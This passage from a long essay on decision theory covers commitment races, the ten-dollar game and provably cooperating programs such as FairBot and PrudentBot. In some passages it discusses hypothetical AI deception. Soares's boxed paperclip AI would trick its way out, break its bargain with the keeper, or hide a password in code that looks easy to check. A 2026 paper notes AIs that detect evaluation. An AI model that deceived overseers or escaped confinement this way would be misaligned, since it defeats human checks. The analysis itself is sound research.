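Richard Ngo suggested adding levels, so that the agent uses stage *f*(*f*(*n*)) to decide how to use stage *f*(*n*), and stage *f*(*n*) to decide how to use stage *n*. Martín Soto answered that this gives more protection against learning too much, but also gives more influence to a very early and foolish stage. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because choosing at the right time means having updated on neither too little nor too much, and to pick the right amount, one would already have to know which information the agent should update on. His objection to a universal rule for *f* seems right, but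 some choices of *f* could still work well on the problems an agent is likely to meet.

The agent also cannot change its policy once it has chosen one. That policy might work out what other policies would do and imitate the best of them, but the early stage isn't guaranteed to pick a policy that does this. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without regretting its earlier choices, but he doubted that his approach would lead to one.

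### Troll Bridge

In the cases above, the designer can trade one kind of error for another, but the Troll Bridge problem seems to defeat policy selection for every function *f* that keeps growing. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses while exploring. Otherwise crossing is safe. A safe crossing is worth 10, staying put 0 and an explosion −10. The agent would do very well by crossing whenever it isn't exploring.

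An agent that starts out thinking the bridge is dangerous never learns otherwise, because it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time. Better starting beliefs would help at first, but Demski sketches a proof, based mainly on ideas from his colleague Sam Eisenstat, that the agent will eventually stop crossing anyway.

Let D be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". Suppose the theorem prover has proved D by stage *f*(*n*), and suppose that the agent crosses. It crossed either because it was exploring or because crossing had the higher estimated payoff. If *n* is large enough, the prices at stage *f*(*n*) agree with what the theorem prover has proved, so the estimated payoff is −10 for crossing and 0 for staying put. The agent must therefore have been exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that if D is provable, D is true.

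The agent's own proof system can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove D without assuming that D is provable. After that, the agent crosses only when it explores. D is then true, but only because the agent acts on it, much as an agent that two-boxes can make "one-boxing leads to $0" true. Choosing a slower-growing *f* delays the proof, but if *f*(*n*) keeps growing, it eventually reaches a stage at which the theorem prover has found the proof.

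Demski said he hadn't checked the sketch in detail, and Christiano didn't believe it. He thought the argument needed more care about what counts as "large enough" and about the use of Löb's theorem, and he suggested considering a trader that starts with 90% of the money in the market and strongly favours crossing. Demski replied that if the inductor sets a sentence's price to $1 as soon as the prover proves it, that trader loses its money at once. If the price only moves quickly towards $1, he said, the proof might fail, though that would surprise him.

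### Learning not to compute

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on learning theory and AI alignment, approaches the weak predictor differently. She prefers to ask what an agent can learn from experience, so she has the agent face the same predictor repeatedly.

Her agent has a computer that can run any program. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate what it will do. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs no programs that require too much computation for the predictor. Otherwise the predictor might, for example, assume that the agent will take both boxes.

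The agent can learn from this that it gets $1,000,000 whenever it avoids expensive programs and takes one box. It might also learn exactly how the predictor responds to each of its states, but this guarantees it only $1,000. An agent that chooses by guaranteed payoff therefore ends up one-boxing without running the expensive programs. In Kosoy's model, unlike in Slepnev's proof-searching agent, running a program is an act with consequences.

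In a later version, the agent has a weak core that can consult a stronger computation but learns not to. The core has to be weak enough for the predictor to predict. Kosoy thinks some requirement like this is unavoidable, because at some point a "predictor" must be too weak to count as one.

Demski pointed out that an agent in the last round of a series of Newcomb-like problems would take both boxes, and that even a weak predictor could foresee this.

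Kosoy answered that an agent that cares very little about the future is right to two-box. Demski accepted this for a predictor whose first guess is fixed, but asked her to suppose that both sides have time to think before the first round and that the predictor has the agent's source code. If the predictor is then likely to be right from the start, a one-boxer earns more even in the first round, and caring little about the future doesn't explain why an agent would two-box.

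Kosoy asked how the agent would know that the predictor was right in the first round. It would have to learn this, perhaps from meeting many predictors. She added that an agent with far more computing power could deliberately do the opposite of what the predictor expects. Demski agreed that it could, but said it had no motive to.

His own suggestion was that the agent spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind. It could notice that deciding early tends to work better when another party is trying to predict it, and then decide early in the real problem. If it noticed this too late, its best option would probably be to take both boxes. Kosoy found the idea fairly reasonable. The suggestion brings the two views closer together, because the agent learns from repeated problems, although it only imagines them. But the agent has to choose suitable practice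 problems and finish practising while the predictor can still follow it.

Kosoy notes that almost any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, but the same algorithms fail in counterfactual mugging and in repeated XOR blackmail. Her own theory, infra-Bayesianism, is meant to handle more of these cases. An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that describe only part of its environment, and it judges each policy by its worst expected payoff across the possibilities that a hypothesis leaves open.

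### Infra-Bayesian experiments in 2026

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent chose a probability *p* of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy α read this policy and predicted one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

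The agent's average payoff is 10 times that probability, plus 1 − *p* for the times it also takes the transparent box. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 changes the payoff by 20α − 11, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing is better when it is below. In results averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent consistently chose the better policy at each level of accuracy.

This confirms that the program works but is weak evidence for Kosoy's answer to the weak predictor. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The predictor could always read the policy, and neither it nor the agent had a limit on computation, so the agent had no demanding calculation to avoid. An EDT agent with the same information would also switch at 0.55. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that EDT one-boxes here, but argue that it does so for the wrong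 reason and can fail in similar problems.

The agent did have to learn in another of their experiments, which had no predictor. It chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. In risky worlds, players of the better-paying machine occasionally lost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not estimate the probability of being in a risky world and instead guarded against the worst case. When 99% of worlds were risky, it suffered a catastrophic loss in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for a standard Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at only 1%. When only 1% of worlds were risky, as the Bayesian agent assumed, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

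## Dividing ten dollars with a player who can simulate you

An agent that settles on its policy early can earn the million from a weak predictor, because the predictor doesn't compete with it for the money. Another player might compete for the money, and that player can also settle on a policy early.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a simple game of this kind, which Slepnev published in 2011, to show a weakness of UDT. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate her completely.

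The human doesn't quite know how UDT works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, since a dollar is the most it can then get. She writes 9, the agent writes 1, and the weaker predictor goes home with $9. (She stops short of 10 because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.)

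### Why the weaker player moves first

Any two numbers that add up to exactly 10 form a Nash equilibrium, so the rules alone don't settle how the players will divide the money. The simulation determines the split, because the agent treats the human's number as fixed and makes the best reply to it. The human knows this, so she can pick whichever split she likes best. The result is the same as if she had committed to her number first and shown it to the agent.

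She can do this without simulating the agent. Unlike the slower player in Dai's Prisoner's Dilemma, she gains by predicting the agent's reply, because the best reply to a high demand is a low one, as in Chicken.

The likeness is clearer in a smaller version of the game from Gram_Stone's (2015) *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Each player writes a number up to 3 and gets that many dollars, but both get nothing if the total is above 3. In practice each chooses between 1 and 2. Writing 1 always earns $1, while writing 2 earns $2 against a 1 and nothing against a 2. If the simulator guesses the human's number correctly with probability *q* and plays the best reply to its guess, she expects 2*q* dollars from writing 2. This is more than $1 whenever the simulator does better than chance (*q* > 1/2), so she should then write 2.

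In the ten-dollar game she needs to be more confident that the agent will give way. Suppose that when she writes 9, the agent gives way with probability *p* and otherwise insists on 5. Writing 9 is worth 9*p*, and writing 5 is worth 5 in either case, so she should write 9 only if *p* is above 5/9.

The human wrote 9 because she expected the agent to write 1. If she had expected it to write 5 regardless, she would have written 5 herself, and this gives the agent a way to do better. Readers of Gram_Stone's post compared her to a rock resting on a car's accelerator, which beats any intelligent driver at Chicken. She differs from the rock because it would be there whatever the other driver was like.

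### Fixing a policy before simulating

Suppose the agent chooses its policy before it runs the simulation, and the human knows the policy and picks the number that earns her the most:

| Agent's policy | Human writes | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the best reply to her number | 9 | $9 | $1 |
| Always write 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| Make the best reply to 5 or less, otherwise write 10 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
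| Always write 9 | 1 | $1 | $9 |

The agent can still simulate her afterwards without losing anything. Under the third policy, simulating her even helps, because the agent gets $7 from a human who unwisely writes 3.

All this requires the human's number to depend on the agent's policy. Soares and Fallenstein's human would write 9 against any powerful predictor, so a UDT agent that knows this about her gets more by writing 1. Suppose instead that the agent doesn't know what kind of human it faces. A share *r* of humans would write 5 on learning that the agent always writes 5, and the rest would write 9 regardless. Always writing 5 earns the agent 5*r* dollars on average. Always writing 1 earns it $1, because everyone then writes 9. The agent therefore earns more by always writing 5 if *r* is greater than one fifth.

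### Refusing some of the time

A firm policy also wastes money when two players have slightly different ideas of what is fair. If one will take no less than $5 and the other no less than $5.01, neither gets anything.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* suggests a softer rule. It concerns the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who thinks an equal split is fair accepts a demand of *D* dollars, where *D* is more than 5, with probability (5/*D*)^1.01. At exactly 5/*D*, the proposer would get $5 on average from any demand. The exponent lowers the probability slightly, so asking for more than $5 earns a little less. The formula gives these results:

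| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

In the ten-dollar game, if the agent's simulation predicts that the human will write 9, the agent would write 1 with probability just below 5/9 and a higher number otherwise. A human who knows this has no reason to write 9. If she writes 6 because she sincerely believes that $6 is her fair share, they still reach a deal about five times in six.

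The rule costs the agent money when the human would demand $9 whatever the agent's policy. The agent then gets 55 cents on average instead of a dollar, and 45% of the time the whole $10 is wasted. Against a mixture of humans, the rule is still better than always giving way if at least about a tenth of them would ask for $5 because of it.

Derek Parfit described a similar drawback in 1984. He imagined a man whose neighbour uses a bomb to force him to work. The man frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. One day the neighbour forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The man ignores him, and both die. Parfit thought it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer, but irrational to ignore that particular threat. A UDT agent would reject the second judgment if ignoring threats was the better policy from the start.

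Agents who always accept unfair offers also create a problem for Arbital's formula. Under the formula, demanding $9 costs the demander only 3 cents on average, so the demand becomes profitable once about 0.7% of the agents she might meet always accept. Arbital acknowledges that a small disincentive could fail for this reason. If a fifth of agents always accept, the rest would have to accept less than 4/9 of the time to deter her. If more than 5/9 always accept, she'll demand $9 even if everyone else always refuses. The rule is also informal, since nobody has derived the fair share from first principles.

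### Commitment races

If a player gains by deciding before learning what the other will do, both have a reason to decide early. Suppose each player can either commit to demanding 9 dollars or wait and make the best reply to what the other has done. If both wait, they split the money equally. If the other player commits with probability *c*, committing is worth 9(1 − *c*) and waiting is worth *c* + 5(1 − *c*), so committing is better as long as *c* is below 80%.

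In the equilibrium where both players behave alike, each therefore commits 80% of the time. They both commit in 64% of games and get nothing. Each player averages $1.80, but would get $5 if both waited. Two exact copies that took their correlation into account would both wait, but players who know little about each other can't count on the other waiting too.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could happen to any agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents don't care about history, including whether someone behaved badly to create their present options. They threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

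Each agent learns about the others as it thinks, and its choices adapt to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent can gain the advantage of being first by committing early in its own thinking, even if the other agent committed years before. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent has a reason to do it before it has thought much.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems rewrite their own code to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and end up in a war that neither wanted. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose two players are dividing $10 and one has no use for more than $6. The Nash solution gives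 each of them $5, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives that player $3.75 and the other $6.25. If each insists on the solution that gives it more, their demands total $11.25.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who saw this coming would commit sooner than is good for them collectively, because they would weigh the value of more thought against the advantage of committing early. He also considers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people, and answers that a program can bind itself far more easily than a person can, by changing its code, and that people do fight when there is no authority over them. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

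A commitment also has no effect on someone who never finds out about it. One reader pointed out that if a driver in Chicken wears a blindfold, the other driver gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel. An agent can likewise choose to compute less by not simulating the other player. In the ten-dollar game, if the human can see that the agent has not simulated her, she has no reason to expect it to choose 1.

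*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025 (ASI is artificial superintelligence), mainly proposed that an agent should not simulate the other side until it has committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the scheme might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster. Two agents that don't simulate each other can still commit to incompatible demands. An agent can also often guess what the other will demand by a short argument, without simulating it.

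Yudkowsky thinks that only foolish agents get into commitment races. If someone demands $6 of the $10, he would agree with probability slightly below 5/6, and their having committed earlier wouldn't change this. He is especially suspicious of any argument that the computationally weaker player should win. Kokotajlo agrees that sensible agents would behave this way, but he isn't confident that people will build AI systems that do.

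Dai was less sure that a solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't have a general theory either, and had only described properties a solution would need.

Another participant objected that an opponent could punish anyone whose idea of a fair share differs from its own. An agent that made the best reply to this policy would adopt the opponent's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky would refuse, so the attempt would leave both him and the opponent worse off. This seems to me the hardest objection to his view, because refusing is worthwhile only if enough opponents respond to it, and each side has to guess how many will before it has learned much about the other.

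Kokotajlo himself suggests that an agent keep thinking, but avoid thinking about what hostile agents are likely to commit to until it has found better ways to bargain. This is more selective than choosing a policy at one early stage of all its reasoning, because the agent puts off only the knowledge that would weaken its position.

### A few defectors among many cooperators

A CDT agent can get the benefits of an early commitment without making one. The CDT program did so against two TDT programs in the contest that Dai (2009) described.

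The same thing happens in a large population whose members meet at random and can't tell whom they are facing. Let *f* be the share of CDT agents. With the contest's payoffs, TDT agents get 5(1 − *f*) on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so they cooperate as long as *f* is below 80%. CDT agents then get 6 − 5*f*, which is 1 more than TDT agents get. If a tenth of the population follows CDT, the CDT agents average 5.5 and the TDT agents average 4.5.

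Dai concluded that a TDT agent would want to turn itself into a CDT agent before the game. Yudkowsky answered that whatever made it want to do so should make it defect without changing its code. Dai replied that the change matters because the other players can read the code. They can recognise a TDT agent that plans to defect, and could deter it by threatening to defect in return. If it rewrites itself, it looks like an agent that followed CDT all along.

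Nesov pointed out that other agents can suspect this trick. The more agents use it, the less reason anyone has to treat a CDT agent as one that was always going to defect. He called such first-mover positions a limited resource. Another limit is that, in the population figures, everyone gets 1 once more than 80% have switched.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a piece of cardboard marked "D" also applies to the human who writes 9. Cardboard that nobody chose does go logically first, though it can't adapt to any other game. The human chose her number by predicting the agent's reply, so assuming that her choice comes first begs the question. Yudkowsky allowed that a small group might profit by defecting if it could somehow go first and nobody could tell its members from a large group of cooperators.

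### When the weaker player can't check

The human in the ten-dollar game gets a share because she can leave the agent with nothing, and because the agent knows exactly what she will do. Soares has argued that agents following logical decision theories, a family that includes UDT and FDT, cooperate when doing so gets them more of what they want, not out of general goodwill towards weaker players.

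For example, if someone fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem without making a prediction, such an agent takes both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, unless enough other players would punish it for doing so. Suppose some opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that cooperate both with them and with rocks. With payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, cooperating with everyone earns 3 from each opponent. Defecting against everyone earns 5 from each rock and 1 from each of the others, so cooperating is better if fewer than half of the opponents are rocks. Soares doubts that the real world contains enough players who would punish an agent for exploiting rocks.

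Soares's main case is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is locked in a box. Its keeper offers to release it in return for half the universe. Soares expects that a real AI would hack or trick its way out, but he sets this aside. Suppose the keeper releases the AI with probability *u* if it would keep the bargain and *v* if it would not. Keeping the bargain is worth *u*/2 to the AI and breaking it is worth *v*, so it keeps the bargain only if *u* is more than twice *v*. A keeper who looks over the code, estimates a 50% chance of honesty and takes the risk would also release an AI that would break the bargain. Then *u* equals *v*, and the AI has no reason to give up half the universe.

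Asking for less makes the condition easier to meet. If the keeper wants only 1% of the universe, *u* has to exceed *v* by only about 1%. But Soares thinks even a request for a single star system would fail, because a superintelligence could become almost certain that the keeper had looked at the wrong part of its code. His conclusion depends on how badly the keeper understands the AI, and he admits his numbers might be wrong.

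Cooperating with a stronger player therefore isn't safe for a weaker one just because the stronger player can simulate it. The keeper must also be able to predict what the AI will do after its release. An AI that would keep its word has a reason to make its code easy to check, but Soares points out that it has a stronger reason to make the code look easy to check while hiding something in it. For instance, the AI could include a password that only a more capable partner would find, then cooperate with partners who know it and betray those who don't.

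## Programs that cooperate by proof

The keeper in Soares's example can read the AI's code but can't work out what the AI will do once it is free. Some programs are simple enough that another program can prove mathematically what they will do. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs, and neither has to run the other.

### FairBot

The simplest program of this kind is FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues studied in 2014. It reads the other player's source code and searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program will cooperate with it:

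```
# FairBot
if PA proves "other_program cooperates with FairBot":
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, since no such proof exists, and cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since the proof is very short.

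Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This result is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it looks as if both will fail to find a proof and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do. At first, all of them either gave the wrong answer or gave a bad argument for the right one.

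### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for "PA proves P". In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that

if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

This theorem was an obstacle in the discussion of policy selection, but it is useful for FairBot because FairBot's code makes □P → P true for one particular P.

Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves P, FairBot's search finds the proof and FairBot cooperates, which makes P true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves P, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

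The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Q be the sentence "if Q is provable, then P". A technique similar to quining makes it possible to write such a sentence in arithmetic. PA can then reason as follows:

1. If Q is provable, then "if Q is provable, then P" is provable, because the two are equivalent.
2. If Q is provable, then "Q is provable" is also provable, because PA can check the proof of Q line by line.
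3. Combining these, if Q is provable, then P is provable.
4. If P is provable, then P is true. (This is the assumption of the theorem, and FairBot's code guarantees it.)
5. So if Q is provable, then P is true. This is equivalent to Q, so PA has now proved Q.
6. Since Q is provable, P is true.

The same reasoning works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, and the second if it finds a proof of A. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each part, so both programs cooperate, which makes "A and B" true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

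This argument depends only on what each program does when it finds a proof. An extra space or a changed comment makes no difference, and the programs can be written in different languages. They can even use different axioms, provided both sets can prove everything provable in some shared system strong enough for the argument.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that two FairBots are also a program equilibrium. With payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, each player gets 3. A player who submits a different program can't get more than 3, because FairBot cooperates with that program only if it cooperates too.

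The outcome depends on which move requires a proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other if they can search for long enough, even though CUPOD looks more trusting than FairBot. If CUPOD finds a proof that it defects against its own copy, it defects, so □P → P holds when P is "CUPOD defects against CUPOD", and P follows by Löb's theorem.

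### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

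A program can't fix this by looking only at how its opponent treats it. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program bases its move only on what PA proves about its opponent's move towards it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then the program also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because PA proves that both bots cooperate with the program, FairBot because PA proves that the program cooperates with it, and CooperateBot because it cooperates with everyone.

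Their alternative, PrudentBot, also considers how the opponent treats a program that always defects (DefectBot). PrudentBot cooperates if it finds both of these proofs:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot

PA+1 is PA with an extra axiom stating that PA is consistent. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the second search fails and PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. FairBot and another PrudentBot both meet the two conditions, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. The first condition prevents other programs from exploiting PrudentBot.

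PrudentBot needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Any proof that FairBot's search fails therefore has to assume that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both of its searches, it would no longer cooperate with copies of itself.

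As with Soares's rocks, whether exploiting CooperateBot is worthwhile depends on which other programs are playing. TitForTatBot, for example, runs its opponent's code against CooperateBot and copies the resulting move, so it cooperates with FairBot but defects against PrudentBot. With our payoffs, PrudentBot earns more than FairBot against a mix of CooperateBots and TitForTatBots only if CooperateBots are more common.

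Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of increasingly cautious versions of FairBot that base their moves on proofs from stronger and stronger assumptions. They state without proof that any program like PrudentBot that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with versions far enough along the series.

### Proofs of limited length

No real computer can search through every proof. Barasz and colleagues wrote that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that all their results would hold for real programs with suitable limits. Critch worked out the details for FairBot.

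Critch measures a proof by its number of characters, because even a three-line proof can contain a line too long for any computer to store. Let □ₖP stand for "P has a proof of at most *k* characters". Let P(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be a computable function that sets the length limit. Critch's theorem is that if the system proves, for every *k*,

□_*f*(*k*) P(*k*) → P(*k*)

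then there is some threshold above which it proves P(*k*) for every *k*.

The theorem requires a proof system that can represent any computable function, write the number *k* in roughly log *k* symbols, and use abbreviations. It also requires *f*(*k*) to grow faster than *E*(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*, where *E*(*n*) is an upper limit on the length of a proof that some given statement has an *n*-character proof. This limits the length of step 2 in the argument above. Critch expects *E*(*n*) to be roughly proportional to *n* in a well-designed system, in which case *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than log *k*.

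For two FairBots that search proofs of up to *k* characters, P(*k*) is the statement that both cooperate, and *f*(*k*) is *k*. If P(*k*) has a proof within the limit, both programs find it and cooperate, so the theorem applies. The two FairBots therefore cooperate once *k* is large enough.

The bounded theorem is proved in the same six steps, with their length tracked. As *k* grows, the number of steps stays the same, and *k* appears in each step only as a string of digits. A *k* of 10¹⁰⁰ has only 333 binary digits. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and fits within it once *k* is large enough.

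Critch's estimate of *E* was an assumption about real systems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a specific system based on PA, that *E*(*n*) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This bound allows much faster growth than a proportional one, but it is enough because the argument uses *E* only for very short proofs. Even 333¹⁶ is about 10⁴⁰, far below 10¹⁰⁰.

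### Too little computing power

If *k* is too small for any useful proof, FairBot defects against everyone, including CooperateBot and a copy of itself. Still, no opponent can exploit it, because it defects when it finds no proof. CUPOD is less safe because it cooperates when it finds no proof that its opponent defects. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a CUPOD that searches proofs of up to 10 characters plays against DefectBot. No proof that short shows that DefectBot defects, so CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

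Suppose a FairBot with a tiny limit meets one with an enormous limit. The weaker one can't find a proof, so it defects. The stronger one can't prove that its opponent cooperates, because that is false, so it defects too, and both get 1. Both players would gain if the weaker one got a faster computer, whereas in Dai's game a player loses by getting one.

We don't know how large the limit has to be. Critch proves that a threshold exists without giving a number, and so do Duclaux and colleagues.

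### Trusting a program that is too big to run

Two programs can cooperate even if their limits on proof length are very different. Critch proves this for programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof, within a certain length, that the opponent will cooperate. That length is the program's own limit plus an allowance for the length of the opponent's code, since a proof about a longer program may need more space. For code of length *ℓ*, the allowance must be greater than 6*f*(2^*ℓ*), where *f*(*k*) grows more slowly than *k* but still meets the condition in the bounded theorem. For any two such programs, there is a threshold such that they cooperate whenever both limits are above it.

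If that threshold is below 10²⁰, for example, a program with a limit of 10²⁰ can cooperate with one whose limit is 10¹⁰⁰. The weaker program could never run the stronger program's whole search, but it can prove what the stronger program would do if it found a proof, which only requires writing out the number 10¹⁰⁰. The proofs about weak predictors used the same shortcut.

A short proof can still be hard to find. If the proof language has 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters. Critch and colleagues have their programs try every string in alphabetical order to keep the mathematics simple, and expect the results to hold for smarter search methods. Oesterheld argues that programs can cooperate with less computation by simulating each other. Critch and colleagues reply that proving can take less computation than simulating if a program starts with statements that might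 close a loop like the one between two FairBots. A player who wants to be trusted could also supply the proof, since a proof is much easier to check than to find.

### What is still unproved

In 2022, Critch and colleagues weren't sure that existing results in logic were enough to establish limited versions of all the programs Barasz and colleagues had described. They listed a limited PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have now built one. It exploits CooperateBot, as intended, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with FairBot or with a copy of itself.

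The difficulty is in PrudentBot's second search, because proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot's search fails. The unlimited PrudentBot uses PA+1 for this, but in Duclaux and colleagues' version the proof has to fit within the same *k* characters that limit FairBot's search.

A proof that a program's search fails, and that the program therefore makes its default move, can be too long for the program to find. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most *k* characters, that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be of something false. So it defects, and any proof that it defects must be longer than *k* characters.

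Duclaux and colleagues connect this to an old question about how long a proof must be to show that no contradiction can be proved in a system in *n* characters or fewer. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof needs at least *n*^ε characters, for some ε above zero. Nobody knows whether about *n* characters are enough. If they aren't, the limited PrudentBot defects against FairBot and a copy of itself.

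Giving PrudentBot a much higher limit for its second search might help. If a search fails, checking every possible proof of up to *k* characters will show this, for any particular *k*. That calculation is finite, so a long enough proof of the failure always exists. But PrudentBot would then need far more computing power than the programs it was assessing.

The same open question affects nine of the 78 pairings among twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied. They settled the other 69 and checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code. Lean checks every step, which reduces the risk of relying on model-written proofs, but readers still have to check that the definitions describe the right programs.

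When FairBot meets CUPOD with the same limit, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code produces CUPOD. In the system that Duclaux and colleagues use, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length. Swapping the moves in both programs therefore reverses both players' moves. But the swap also turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. No program can exploit FairBot, so FairBot is the one that defects.

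Another result corrects the 2022 paper's example of DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, but with a large enough limit it defects against everyone. If DIMCID finds the proof, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the whole statement true whatever the opponent does. This meets the condition for Löb's theorem, so the proof exists. The agent that two-boxes after proving that one-boxing leads to $0 makes a similar mistake.

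### When the code is only partly visible

So far, each program has been able to read all of its opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that are given only a list of possible opponents and the probability of each. Their version of FairBot checks which programs on the list it can prove would cooperate with it, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total is at least a threshold α.

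An opponent can exploit this version. Suppose α is 80% and FairBot assigns an 85% probability to facing another FairBot and 15% to facing DefectBot. FairBot then cooperates, and gets the worst payoff if the opponent is DefectBot.

Players also cannot sustain cooperation if they can secretly change what their programs do. Suppose each player can always swap their program for another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the player wants. If both programs were cooperating, either player could switch to one that defects, and the opponent would still cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in this case, if neither player randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

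You might test a program on a set of inputs before deciding whether to trust it. This deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish your tests from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues point out that people have the same concern about AI systems that can detect when they are being evaluated.

They also ran simulations with eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD, CooperateBot, DefectBot and TitForTatBot. Two programs scored 2 each if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and its partner lost 1. Programs that scored above average became more common over time. When the programs could identify each other exactly, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended up fully cooperative. FairBot survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

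The researchers then made similar programs harder to tell apart. In one version, programs were similar if they made the same moves against most opponents. In the other, they were similar if their code had a similar structure. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Full cooperation required at least these levels:

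| Probability required to cooperate (α) | Transparency needed, by behaviour | Transparency needed, by code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

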